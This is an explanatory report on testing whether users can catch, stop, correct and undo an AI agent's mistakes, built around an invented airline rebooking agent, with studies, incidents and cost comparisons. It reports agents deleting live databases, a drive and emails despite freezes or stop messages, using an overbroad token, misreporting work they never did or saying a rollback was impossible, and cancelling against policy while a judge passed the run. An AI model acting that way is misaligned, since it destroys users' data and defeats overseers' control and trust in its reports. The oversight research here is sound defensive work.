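With the redesigned record, accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either record. The gain came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old record and none with the new one. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect this was because green check marks appeared even beside requirements that the agent had wrongly counted as met.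 Participants took less time to correctly reject an answer with the new record, about 230 seconds compared with 271.

The samples were small and the users unusual, since all of them worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies. Participants judged answers to questions on the web, and had to imagine having asked those questions. The rise in misplaced confidence rests on 11 judgements for each display, and its 95% interval only just excludes zero. The interval for accuracy includes both a substantial improvement and a decline. The studies therefore can't show that better records fail to help users catch errors, but they give the airline good reason not to treat passengers' greater confidence as proof that a display is better.

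The source of the record matters as well as its layout. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work, and found 6,623. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent reported actions it never took. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. These posts show the danger of letting an agent write the only account of its own work, though they don't measure how often agents report falsely, because people choose what to post. The researchers recommend evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or replays. The airline could take the flight number, date and fare in its record directly from the booking system.

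### What 36 programmers checked and missed

The coding study shows in more detail how checking fails. Participants had to get the agent's code through automatic checks, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds and still passed. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

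Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect or not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator of whether they had fixed it, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they had not. Time was a clearer indicator, at 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

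In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those their extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they examined a specific risk. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those the participant saw the evidence and did not realise what it meant. Telling passengers to "check your booking carefully" is therefore unlikely to achieve much. They need to see the comparison that would expose a mistake, such as the date they asked for beside the date on the ticket.

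Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but more skilled programmers would be expected to fix more defects. An agent can produce work that its users could not have produced themselves, which makes it hard for them to check. If the airline tested only frequent flyers, it would probably overestimate how many passengers notice errors, so it will need to look at groups of passengers separately.

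The study also suggests that people quickly become less vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It is consistent with an earlier interview in which one person said they stopped paying attention once they knew the AI was doing a good job.

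The participants were between 19 and 35 and worked on short exercises in a laboratory while wearing smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Some said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% on one exercise to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. There is no general detection rate that the airline could use, so it has to test its own display with its own passengers.

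### Testing the rebooking agent with a wrong date

Suppose an airline recruits 40 passengers (the example is invented). The agent handles some rebookings correctly for each of them, then selects a flight on the wrong date. The airline will calculate a 95% interval for the share of passengers who notice the error before the purchase. It decided before the test that the lower end must exceed 70%.

Only 22 of the 40 notice, which is 55%. A standard formula for the interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

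$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share who noticed, *n* is the number of passengers and *z* is 1.96. It gives 40% to 69%. The display fails, and testing more passengers would probably not save it, because even the upper end of the interval is below 70%.

The recordings show why. The summary opened with a green tick and the words "Your trip is rebooked", with the date in small type underneath. In the redesign, the date the passenger asked for and the date in the booking system appear side by side, directly above the purchase button. The airline tests this version with 40 new passengers, because the original 40 now know what to look for. This time 36 notice (90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%), so the redesign clears the floor.

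That result applies only to wrong dates. A display that draws attention to the date may not help a passenger notice that the new flight leaves from another airport, so the airline has to plant other errors too. It also has to check that passengers have not started rejecting correct bookings.

Forty passengers is a small sample for a rule this strict. At least 34 of them must notice the wrong date for the lower end to exceed 70%. If 85% of all passengers would notice it, which is well above the floor, a test with 40 people has only about a 61% chance of passing, while a test with 160 has over a 99% chance. A team that can test only 40 people can expect to hold back some good displays.

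### If the results are reliable, do users need to follow along?

People who book through a human travel agent rarely ask which screens the agent looked at. If the rebooking agent nearly always gets the flight right, testing whether passengers notice mistakes may seem like a poor use of effort. Checking also uses up the time the agent is supposed to save. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Dissanayake and colleagues agree that users should not have to be constantly vigilant, but want them to recognise when a quick check is not enough.

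Much of this is right. None of the five questions requires a passenger to follow every step, and greater reliability can achieve more than a better display. If an agent gets a share *e* of bookings wrong, and passengers notice a share *d* of the errors, then the share of bookings that are both wrong and unnoticed is

$$e(1-d)$$

An agent that gets 1% of bookings wrong makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 bookings. Passengers miss 45 of them if they notice 55%, or 10 if they notice 90%. If the developers instead cut the error rate to 0.1% without changing the display, the agent makes 10 mistakes and passengers miss between four and five.

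However, the calculation treats *d* as fixed, and *d* may well fall as the agent improves. In the coding study, one correct task seemed to be enough to make people less watchful, and hundreds of correct bookings could have the same effect. The remaining mistakes would then reach passengers who have almost stopped checking. A laboratory test will tend to overstate how many errors users catch in real use, because errors are common in the test and participants know they are being watched.

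Reliability figures also depend on a definition of a right answer that the user may not share. In the aquarium task, Magentic-UI assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption. The agent could only have found out where the family lived by asking. Similarly, the rebooking agent might correctly find the earliest available seat for a passenger who would rather travel the next morning with their family.

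The airline can therefore let the agent search without interrupting passengers, since a search changes nothing and few people will want to read about it. Before a purchase, the airline should show passengers the date, airports and price, along with anything the agent has assumed about what they want. It could accept a lower detection rate for a seat that passengers can release for free than for a nonrefundable ticket.

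## Testing whether users can stop, correct and undo the agent

A passenger who notices that the rebooking agent has picked the wrong date still needs a way to prevent or reverse the purchase. They could change the plan, refuse the purchase, pause or stop the agent, undo the booking, or ask for a member of staff. They could also have set a limit beforehand. These options work at different times and fail in different ways, so the airline has to test each one separately.

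Wang and colleagues sorted many of their 695 incidents by the kind of control that was missing. In 81, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. In 60, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. High-autonomy agents were involved in 54 of these 60, but in only 35% of all incidents. In 42, someone tried to stop the agent or hand the matter to a person but did not regain control, and in 42 the people affected could not undo the damage or get it put right. Like the study's other counts, these overlap and reflect press coverage.

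Users' own accounts also suggest that control is a weak point. Ma, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. People had usually got what mattered to them when they wrote about the agent's results, but mostly had not when they wrote about supervising it.

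### Limits set before the agent starts

A user can type a limit, such as a maximum fare, into the conversation, or the product can enforce it in software. These methods work very differently, though they may look the same on screen.

When a user types a limit, the language model receives it as text, along with the task, the earlier messages and whatever the agent has read, and generates the next step from all of this. The typed limit makes a forbidden step less likely but cannot rule it out. An enforced limit operates outside the model. For example, if the payment system rejects every charge above a passenger's maximum, the agent cannot buy a more expensive ticket, even if the model badly misreads the request.

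In 2025, Replit's agent deleted founder Jason Lemkin's database after he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. The freeze was only a typed instruction, and the agent could still reach the live data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit then automatically separated customers' development databases from their live ones. If an agent working on the development database ignores a freeze, the live data is now unaffected.

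A typed limit failed in another way for Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. According to Yue's explanation, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. Compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing the inbox. Short tests cannot reveal this fault, so the airline should also test typed limits in sessions long enough to trigger compaction.

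Enforced limits work best in layers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested restrictions on the agent's process, files, network access, request rate and budget. If a harmful action gets through one layer, the next still caps the damage. However, tighter limits also block useful work. For example, a passenger who sets a low maximum fare may be stranded when only expensive seats are left.

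An enforced limit is also useless if it is too broad. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found an access token for Railway, which hosted the company's data. PocketOS had obtained the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to delete the live database. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers could choose narrower tokens, but the set-up process did not make clear which one they needed. A limit can also fail when an agent inherits an employee's permissions, as Amazon's Kiro did.

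The airline also should not count on passengers to write good limits. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. The participants set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and a person then explicitly approved most of the overreach. The airline should therefore supply sensible limits and let passengers tighten them.

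The airline can test the maximum fare by giving the agent cases in which every remaining seat costs more than the maximum, and others in which a later message seems to contradict it. It should also send charges above the maximum straight to the payment system, without the agent, because an enforced limit has to work whatever the model produces.

### Editing the plan

Some agents show a plan and let the user change it before the work starts. Users seem to take this step seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted, and rejecting those is also a useful correction because it happens before the agent has acted.

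Reading a plan takes time, though usually only once per task. The main weakness of reviewing a plan in advance is that people often don't know what they want until they see a choice. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste might not mention a brand until they saw the agent about to choose the wrong one. In another experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during the task to confirming only at the end.

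The agent may also depart from the plan. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the practitioner expected. To test for this, the airline can plant a wrong assumption in the plan, such as that the passenger is travelling alone. It can then ask participants to correct the assumption and check whether the booking follows the correction.

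### Approval prompts and fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Its users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives a better idea of how people decide. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

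Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only six that the testers had refused.

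Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not hurt them, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more careful. Even if people actually rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them. The fall over a session is especially informative because all the testers were in the same artificial setting.

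People treat requests differently when they can see the difference. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Almost everyone was more comfortable granting permission to read than other kinds of access, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. This suggests asking less often and saving prompts for actions that matter. Huang and Zhou describe a gate that works this way. Software sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they could do, then blocks forbidden ones, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The weak point is the sorting, because no one reviews a dangerous action that the software classes as low-risk.

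The agent also has to interpret the scope of a refusal correctly. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of a whole approach, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A passenger who rejects a flight through Frankfurt may dislike that flight or may want to avoid all connections. If the agent can't tell which, it may offer five more connecting flights, and the passenger is likely to be clicking without reading by the last one.

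The rebooking agent should therefore ask for the passenger's approval once, before the purchase. An automated check could catch a charge to the wrong card but not a departure time the passenger would dislike, so the agent still needs to ask. To test for fatigue, the airline should plant the error in both an early and a late request and compare how many passengers refuse each.

### Pausing and taking over

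A pause suspends the work so the user can correct the agent. In a takeover, the user does some steps directly, such as choosing the seat, and may then hand control back.

Huq and colleagues recorded 20 people as they completed 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Participants stepped in mainly to correct mistakes or free the agent when it was stuck in a loop, to steer it towards preferences they had not stated or it had overlooked, and to help with things it handled badly, such as drop-down menus. Some also took over when they feared the agent would make a mistake they could not reverse.

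The participants worked in four ways. One group hardly intervened. Another intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task without the agent. A third intervened often and took turns with the agent, and the fourth made short, early corrections and handed control back. The study had only 20 participants, so the group sizes are weak evidence of how common each style is. Still, a product that offers only a final "confirm" button suits the first style much better than the other three. The airline should recruit enough people to see several styles, and check that a passenger who takes over can hand the task back without the agent repeating or reversing what they did.

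More experienced users seem to rely more on interruption. Anthropic studied this among Claude Code users in early 2026. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and begun to watch for trouble instead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of the study, cautions that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the shift may reflect people changing their settings as they learned the product. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

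Supervision of this kind works only while the user is paying attention. Some agents have a "watch mode" that requires the user to be present on sensitive sites, but Feng and colleagues point out that people can be present but distracted. Wang and colleagues cite the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. The driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged on the final trip, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

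A pause must also leave the task in a safe state. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort immediately or finish its current step. The worst time to interrupt a rebooking would be after the agent has given up the old seat but before it has bought the new one. The airline can avoid this by always securing the new seat first.

### Stopping an agent that is already acting

When Yue saw the OpenClaw agent clearing the inbox, she used her phone to tell it to stop. The messages Willison reproduces, sent from 6:01 to 6:03 PM, became increasingly urgent, but the agent kept going. Yue had to get to the computer to end the program, and by then the agent had removed more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues describe these as irreversibly deleted, but The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent as saying it had "bulk-trashed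 and archived" them, so some may have been recoverable.

A typed "stop", like a typed limit, is only a message for the model to process, so the model may not follow it. A proper stop control cuts off the agent's access to its tools, whatever the model does next. It also has to work from wherever the user gives instructions. In the incidents Wang and colleagues describe, people who regained control often did so from outside the product. One man could not silence his Alexa speaker from his phone, and it stopped only when police entered the flat and unplugged it.

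Stopping the agent may not stop work it has already passed on. An Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians to faults by mistake while staff tried to halt it, and halting it would not have recalled the technicians already on the road. At the airline, a stop command also has to reach the payment system, or a charge already in the queue will go through.

Stopping the agent takes little effort, but it leaves the task unfinished, which can discourage users from doing it. The screen should therefore make clear what will happen to the booking if the passenger presses the stop button.

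### Measuring the time to an effective stop

A stop button is useful only if people can use it in time. The airline can test this by comparing two intervals, both starting when the problem first becomes visible. One ends when the agent can have no further effect, and the other ends at the irreversible act. The first interval has three parts:

$$t_{\text{stop}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{halt}}$$

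To stop the agent, the user has to notice the problem, decide what to do and find the control, and then the system has to halt. The intervention succeeds if the total time for these steps, $t_{\text{stop}}$, is shorter than the time until the agent does something irreversible.

The airline should use the booking and payment logs to determine when the first interval ends, because a screen can show "stopped" while a purchase is still going through. The airline can measure $t_{\text{halt}}$ without recruiting participants by sending thousands of stop commands at random moments, including during a payment and over a poor connection. Measuring the other two parts requires participants, who should use their own phones where possible.

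In the same invented example, some passengers have authorised the agent to buy a suitable seat without asking again. The agent shows the seat it has chosen and buys it 4 seconds later. The airline gives 40 users a rebooking in which the agent picks the wrong city. The city is shown in large type so that the test measures how quickly users can stop the agent more than how quickly they notice the mistake. Half of them need more than 6 seconds to stop the agent, and 90% manage it within 21 seconds. The agent would therefore have bought the wrong ticket for at least 20 of the 40. A bigger stop button might save a second or two, which is far too little for the slower users.

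The airline adds a 30-second hold between the agent reserving the seat and paying for it. This gives the 36 users who stopped the agent within 21 seconds at least 9 seconds to spare. Other passengers can't buy the seat during the hold, so the delay does the user little harm.

The effect on bookings depends on noticing as well. If *e* is again the error rate, *d* the share of errors that passengers notice, and *s* the share of noticed errors that they stop in time, the share of bookings that end in a wrong purchase is

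$$e(1-ds)$$

If the agent makes 10,000 bookings, gets 1% of them wrong, and passengers notice 90% of the errors, they spot 90 of the 100 mistakes. If half of those passengers stop the agent in time, the most the 4-second version would allow, 55 wrong purchases go through. If 90% of them stop it in time, 19 go through.

The hold still needs its own test with new participants, preferably more than 40. A countdown may lead some people to wait until the last few seconds and others to assume they have already paid. The airline should also find out why four users took longer than 21 seconds. If they were using a screen reader, for example, a longer hold might not be the right remedy.

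Some actions happen too quickly for a stop button to help. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that deleting the database took nine seconds, in a single request to Railway. Nobody was watching for it, and once the request was sent, there was nothing left to interrupt. Only a limit set beforehand or a way to recover the data could have protected the company.

### Undo depends on what the action leaves intact

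An undo button can restore only what still exists. Software can undo moving a file to the recycle bin because the contents stay on the disk. A permanent deletion bypasses the bin, and an undo button added afterwards can't bring the file back. Wang and colleagues therefore treat reversibility as a question of what the agent is permitted to do, rather than a feature designers can add to the interface later.

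In 2025, a photographer in Greece, identified only as Tassos M, lost files while using Google's Antigravity to build software for sorting pictures. The agent was trying to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* gives the command it ran, which targeted the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder and bypassed the recycle bin. The user had chosen Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that he could not recover the files, although he had copies of most of them on another drive. An approval prompt might not have helped, since he was not a developer and the command was short and technical. If the software had allowed the agent to delete only inside the project folder, the command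 could not have erased the rest of the drive.

The agent at PocketOS deleted data through Railway's API, the channel through which programs send requests, and the API carried out deletions immediately. Railway's website held every deletion for 48 hours, so a customer who clicked the wrong button could reverse it. Crane believed that the backups had gone as well, but Abdelwahab explains that they only appeared unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the company got its data back, apparently in full. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Other companies should check for the same gap, because many built their safeguards into screens designed for people, and an agent may never use those screens.

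An agent may also be wrong about whether its actions can be undone. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up. Users need a way to undo actions without relying on the agent, and accurate information about how long they can use it.

To test undoing, the airline records the state of the booking, the payment and the seat, lets the agent make a change, asks a user to undo it, and compares the result with the original record. It should repeat the test with the undo requested immediately, an hour later and the next day. Some bookings will fail the test because a fare is nonrefundable or another passenger has taken the old seat. The airline could then restrict the agent to refundable fares unless the passenger approves a specific nonrefundable ticket, though this would raise the price of some rebookings.

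### Handing the task to a person

When nothing else works, the passenger needs to reach a member of staff. There is little evidence on handoffs from agents to staff. Wang and colleagues count failed handoffs together with failed stops, so their 42 incidents do not show how often the handoff itself failed.

The agent may not recognise a passenger's request for help from staff, or may keep acting after handing the case to them. The passenger may wait in a queue while the last seats sell out, then have to explain everything again to someone who cannot change the booking. Handing cases to staff is the most expensive form of intervention for the airline because of the staff time it takes, and demand will be highest on days when storms cancel dozens of flights.

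A test in a quiet week would miss most of these problems. The airline should simulate a day of mass cancellations and measure how long passengers wait for someone with the authority to fix the booking. It should also check that the agent has stopped acting, that any held seat stays held during the wait, and that the employee can see what the agent has already done.

### Article 14 and the risk of a formality

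Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Article does not specify how quickly the system must stop or what share of errors an overseer should catch.

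These duties would probably not apply to the rebooking agent. Even where they apply, the overseers are usually staff of the organisation using the system, so compliance would not guarantee that a customer can stop the system. The Article is still a useful checklist, especially because it requires a safe state.

The main criticism of such requirements is that oversight can become a formality. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may skip an approval step, that the step may be missing for the one action that matters, and that it can "decay into a rubber stamp". The organisation can then point to a person who approved the action, although that person had little chance of catching the mistake.

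Article 14 partly addresses this. It calls for effective oversight and for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness may not be enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated. To show that its oversight works, a company has to measure how often people catch a problem and stop it in time.

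After release, the airline could keep measuring the share of errors caught by any staff who approve the agent's bookings. It would occasionally add a planted error to their queue and block the purchase if they approved it. If the share they catch falls to a few per cent, more reminders to be careful are unlikely to help much. The airline would do better to cut the number of approval requests or have the software block the action outright.

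## Comparing the agent with simpler alternatives

The airline's second release condition is that the rebooking agent serves passengers better than the menu form or the fixed workflow would. Even an agent that passes every test of understanding and control can be the wrong choice if a cheaper option could rebook the same passengers. The airline can only find this out by testing the alternatives too.

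### Which alternatives to test

An agent usually has five rivals:

1. No change, meaning whatever users do now.
2. An ordinary form or rule, with no language model.
3. A single model call, which answers once and takes no actions.
4. A fixed workflow.
5. A person doing the work alone.

At the airline, making no change and using an ordinary form are the same alternative, because passengers already use the menu form. A single model call could suggest a flight from a passenger's message, but it could not check for seats or hold one. It is therefore a weak alternative here, though it may be the strongest one for a product that drafts or summarises text. The alternative of a person working alone would be an employee on the phone line.

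The fixed workflow is the closest alternative because it can use the same model and tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with a workflow and moving to an agent only if the task needs the model to choose the next step. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports similar advice to try a single model call first, supported by retrieved documents and examples. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 conference talks by practitioners and found that some teams start with very few agents and add more only when they can measure a gain.

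Many teams skip the comparison. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Of those who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. But the survey covered only teams whose agents were in live or pilot use, so it left out any that had tried an agent and returned to a simpler alternative.

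The agents in that study were also simple. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of steps in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has freedom only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in an isolated test environment. Teams may have loosened these limits since the interviews. Still, many products that companies call agents are probably close to fixed workflows, and their developers could benefit from testing how much freedom each step requires.

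### Making the comparison fair

Every version should be tested on the same cases, with the same flights available and the same definition of a resolved case. Using the same cases also shows where the versions differ. Suppose the agent resolves 91 of 100 cases and the workflow resolves 88. The agent might have resolved everything the workflow did and three more. Or it might have resolved nine that the workflow missed and failed on six that the workflow resolved. The totals are the same, but in the second scenario six passengers are worse off with the agent.

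*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) calls a mistake of this kind a "counterfactual miss" and shows that it can matter far more than its frequency suggests. Its opening example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi service. In September 2023, a report found that Cruise's taxis in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ones. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The accident hardly changed the statistics, but California withdrew Cruise's licence because a human driver would not have made that mistake. Before release, the airline should therefore read every case that the workflow resolved and the agent did not.

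The versions should use the same language model where possible. Otherwise the airline cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the design or the model. A workflow may also run well on a cheaper model, so the airline could run another round of tests in which each design uses the model it would have in service.

Equal tuning is easier to neglect. A team that has worked on its agent for months may compare it with a workflow written in an afternoon. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, avoided this by using software to improve each method's prompts, with the same maximum budget for every method. On programming problems, tuning the prompt for a single model call raised its accuracy on the validation problems from 20% to 82%. The tuned prompt explained how to read the input and format the answer, which the original had left vague. Tuning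 only the elaborate methods would have made them look far better than a single call, for reasons that had little to do with their design.

The comparison also needs the full cost of each version. The average cost per case is

$$C = r + v + (1-p)\,u$$

where *r* is the cost of running the version once, *v* is the cost of checking its work, *p* is the share of cases it resolves, and *u* is the average cost of a case it leaves unresolved, including any repair. Teams can easily overlook *v*, since users often do the checking. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, 18% of respondents mentioned the cost of verifying output, and one wrote that prompting and reviewing can end up taking longer than the agent saves.

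*Efficient Agents* (2025) compares designs by "cost-of-pass", the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. This measure suits tasks where a failed attempt wastes only the money spent on it, such as a programming exercise with automatic tests. But a failed rebooking leaves a passenger at the airport, so the airline also needs to include *u*.

### What comparisons with simpler designs have found

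Two papers from 2024 made the case for simple baselines. *AI Agents That Matter*, by a group at Princeton University, found that simple strategies, such as calling a model again when its code failed the tests, could match elaborate coding agents for much less money. It called for evaluations to report cost alongside accuracy. *Agentless* tested a pipeline that repaired software bugs in a fixed order: locating the fault, writing a repair and validating it. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, this pipeline worked better than agents that planned their own steps.

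*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by several of the Princeton researchers, measured cost and accuracy on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. For each benchmark, it identified the runs with the best accuracy for their cost. These included the most expensive run on only one benchmark. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two agents used different models, so their design may not explain the whole difference in cost. Every chart also includes a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, because an organisation can always decide not to deploy an agent.

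The leaderboard compares agents with other agents. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, made the comparison the airline needs, testing a fixed workflow, an agent and a single call on 19 tasks with the same model. These are the averages and three of the tasks, with the cost per 100 cases:

| | Fixed workflow | Agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
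| Average of 19 tasks | 64% for $0.70 | 56% for $1.66 | 47% for $0.44 |
| Applying airline fee rules | 98% for $0.97 | 89% for $2.40 | 41% for $1.12 |
| Retail customer service | 52% for $4.75 | 56% for $7.03 | 11% for $3.50 |
| Questions about a small table | 63% for $0.21 | 72% for $0.54 | 93% for $0.05 |

The workflow beat the agent on 12 of the 19 tasks and was cheaper on all of them. However, the researchers spent about six weeks improving the workflows by hand, while the agent had the same tools but only a default prompt. When they also tuned the prompts for the single call, its average rose to 56%, level with the agent's. The agent's seven wins over the workflow are therefore more convincing than its losses. One of those wins was in retail customer service, which resembles rebooking because the agent talks to a customer and changes an order.

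Extra model calls bring smaller gains when the single call is tuned equally well. Leins and colleagues tested three ways of using several calls: revising an answer, picking the best of three, and having two copies of the model debate. Averaged across five models, the largest gain over a tuned single call on any benchmark was 4.6 percentage points, and these methods used roughly two to four times as many tokens (the units of text for which model suppliers charge) as a plain single call. The gains were no larger on harder problems, so a team should not assume that difficult cases justify a complicated design. The problems were in mathematics, chess and programming, and the models had no tools, so the results cannot show how much the rebooking agent gains from being able to search for another route when the first is full.

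On some tasks, an elaborate design performs much better than a simple one. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tested language models on turning factory scheduling problems into working code. A single call succeeded in 14.8% of runs, one agent in 33.3%, and a workflow that divided the job among several agents in 59.3%. On other tasks, even the language model may be unnecessary. *System 1 agents* (2026) tested how well agents built on language models and simpler systems that run locally turned a request into the right tool call. The simpler systems chose the tool more accurately in 76 of 108 pairings and less accurately in five, though the results were closer when the systems had to fill in the details of the call. Because the best design depends on the task, the airline can't rely on anyone else's comparison.

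### Success over repeated runs

Many benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each case. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is

$$p^k$$

An agent with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the agent will work all week.

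Runs of the same case are rarely independent. If an agent always resolves nine cases in ten and always fails on the other one, 90% of cases will pass eight runs in a row. If it instead has a 90% chance of resolving any case on each run, only 43% will. The average success rate is the same, but the consistent agent is much easier to manage, because the airline can find out which cases it fails on (bookings with a pet, perhaps) and send them to staff. The only way to tell the two agents apart is to run each case several times.

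The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) models the reliability of a workflow as the product of the reliabilities of its parts. For a system to complete an eight-step task 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 98.7% of the time. This favours designs with few model calls. But this calculation underestimates the reliability of an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes. On the benchmarks where Kapoor and colleagues examined this, runs in which the agent fixed an error were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed.

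### Graders that pass failed runs

Running three versions several times on hundreds of cases produces more results than people can read, so teams often have a language model read each transcript and judge whether the run succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 simulated customer requests from the airline and retail parts of the tau2-bench benchmark.

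In one run, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow them to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. When the judge assessed the same runs twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on only 56.2% of runs. Repeating an assessment is therefore a poor way to check a judge's accuracy.

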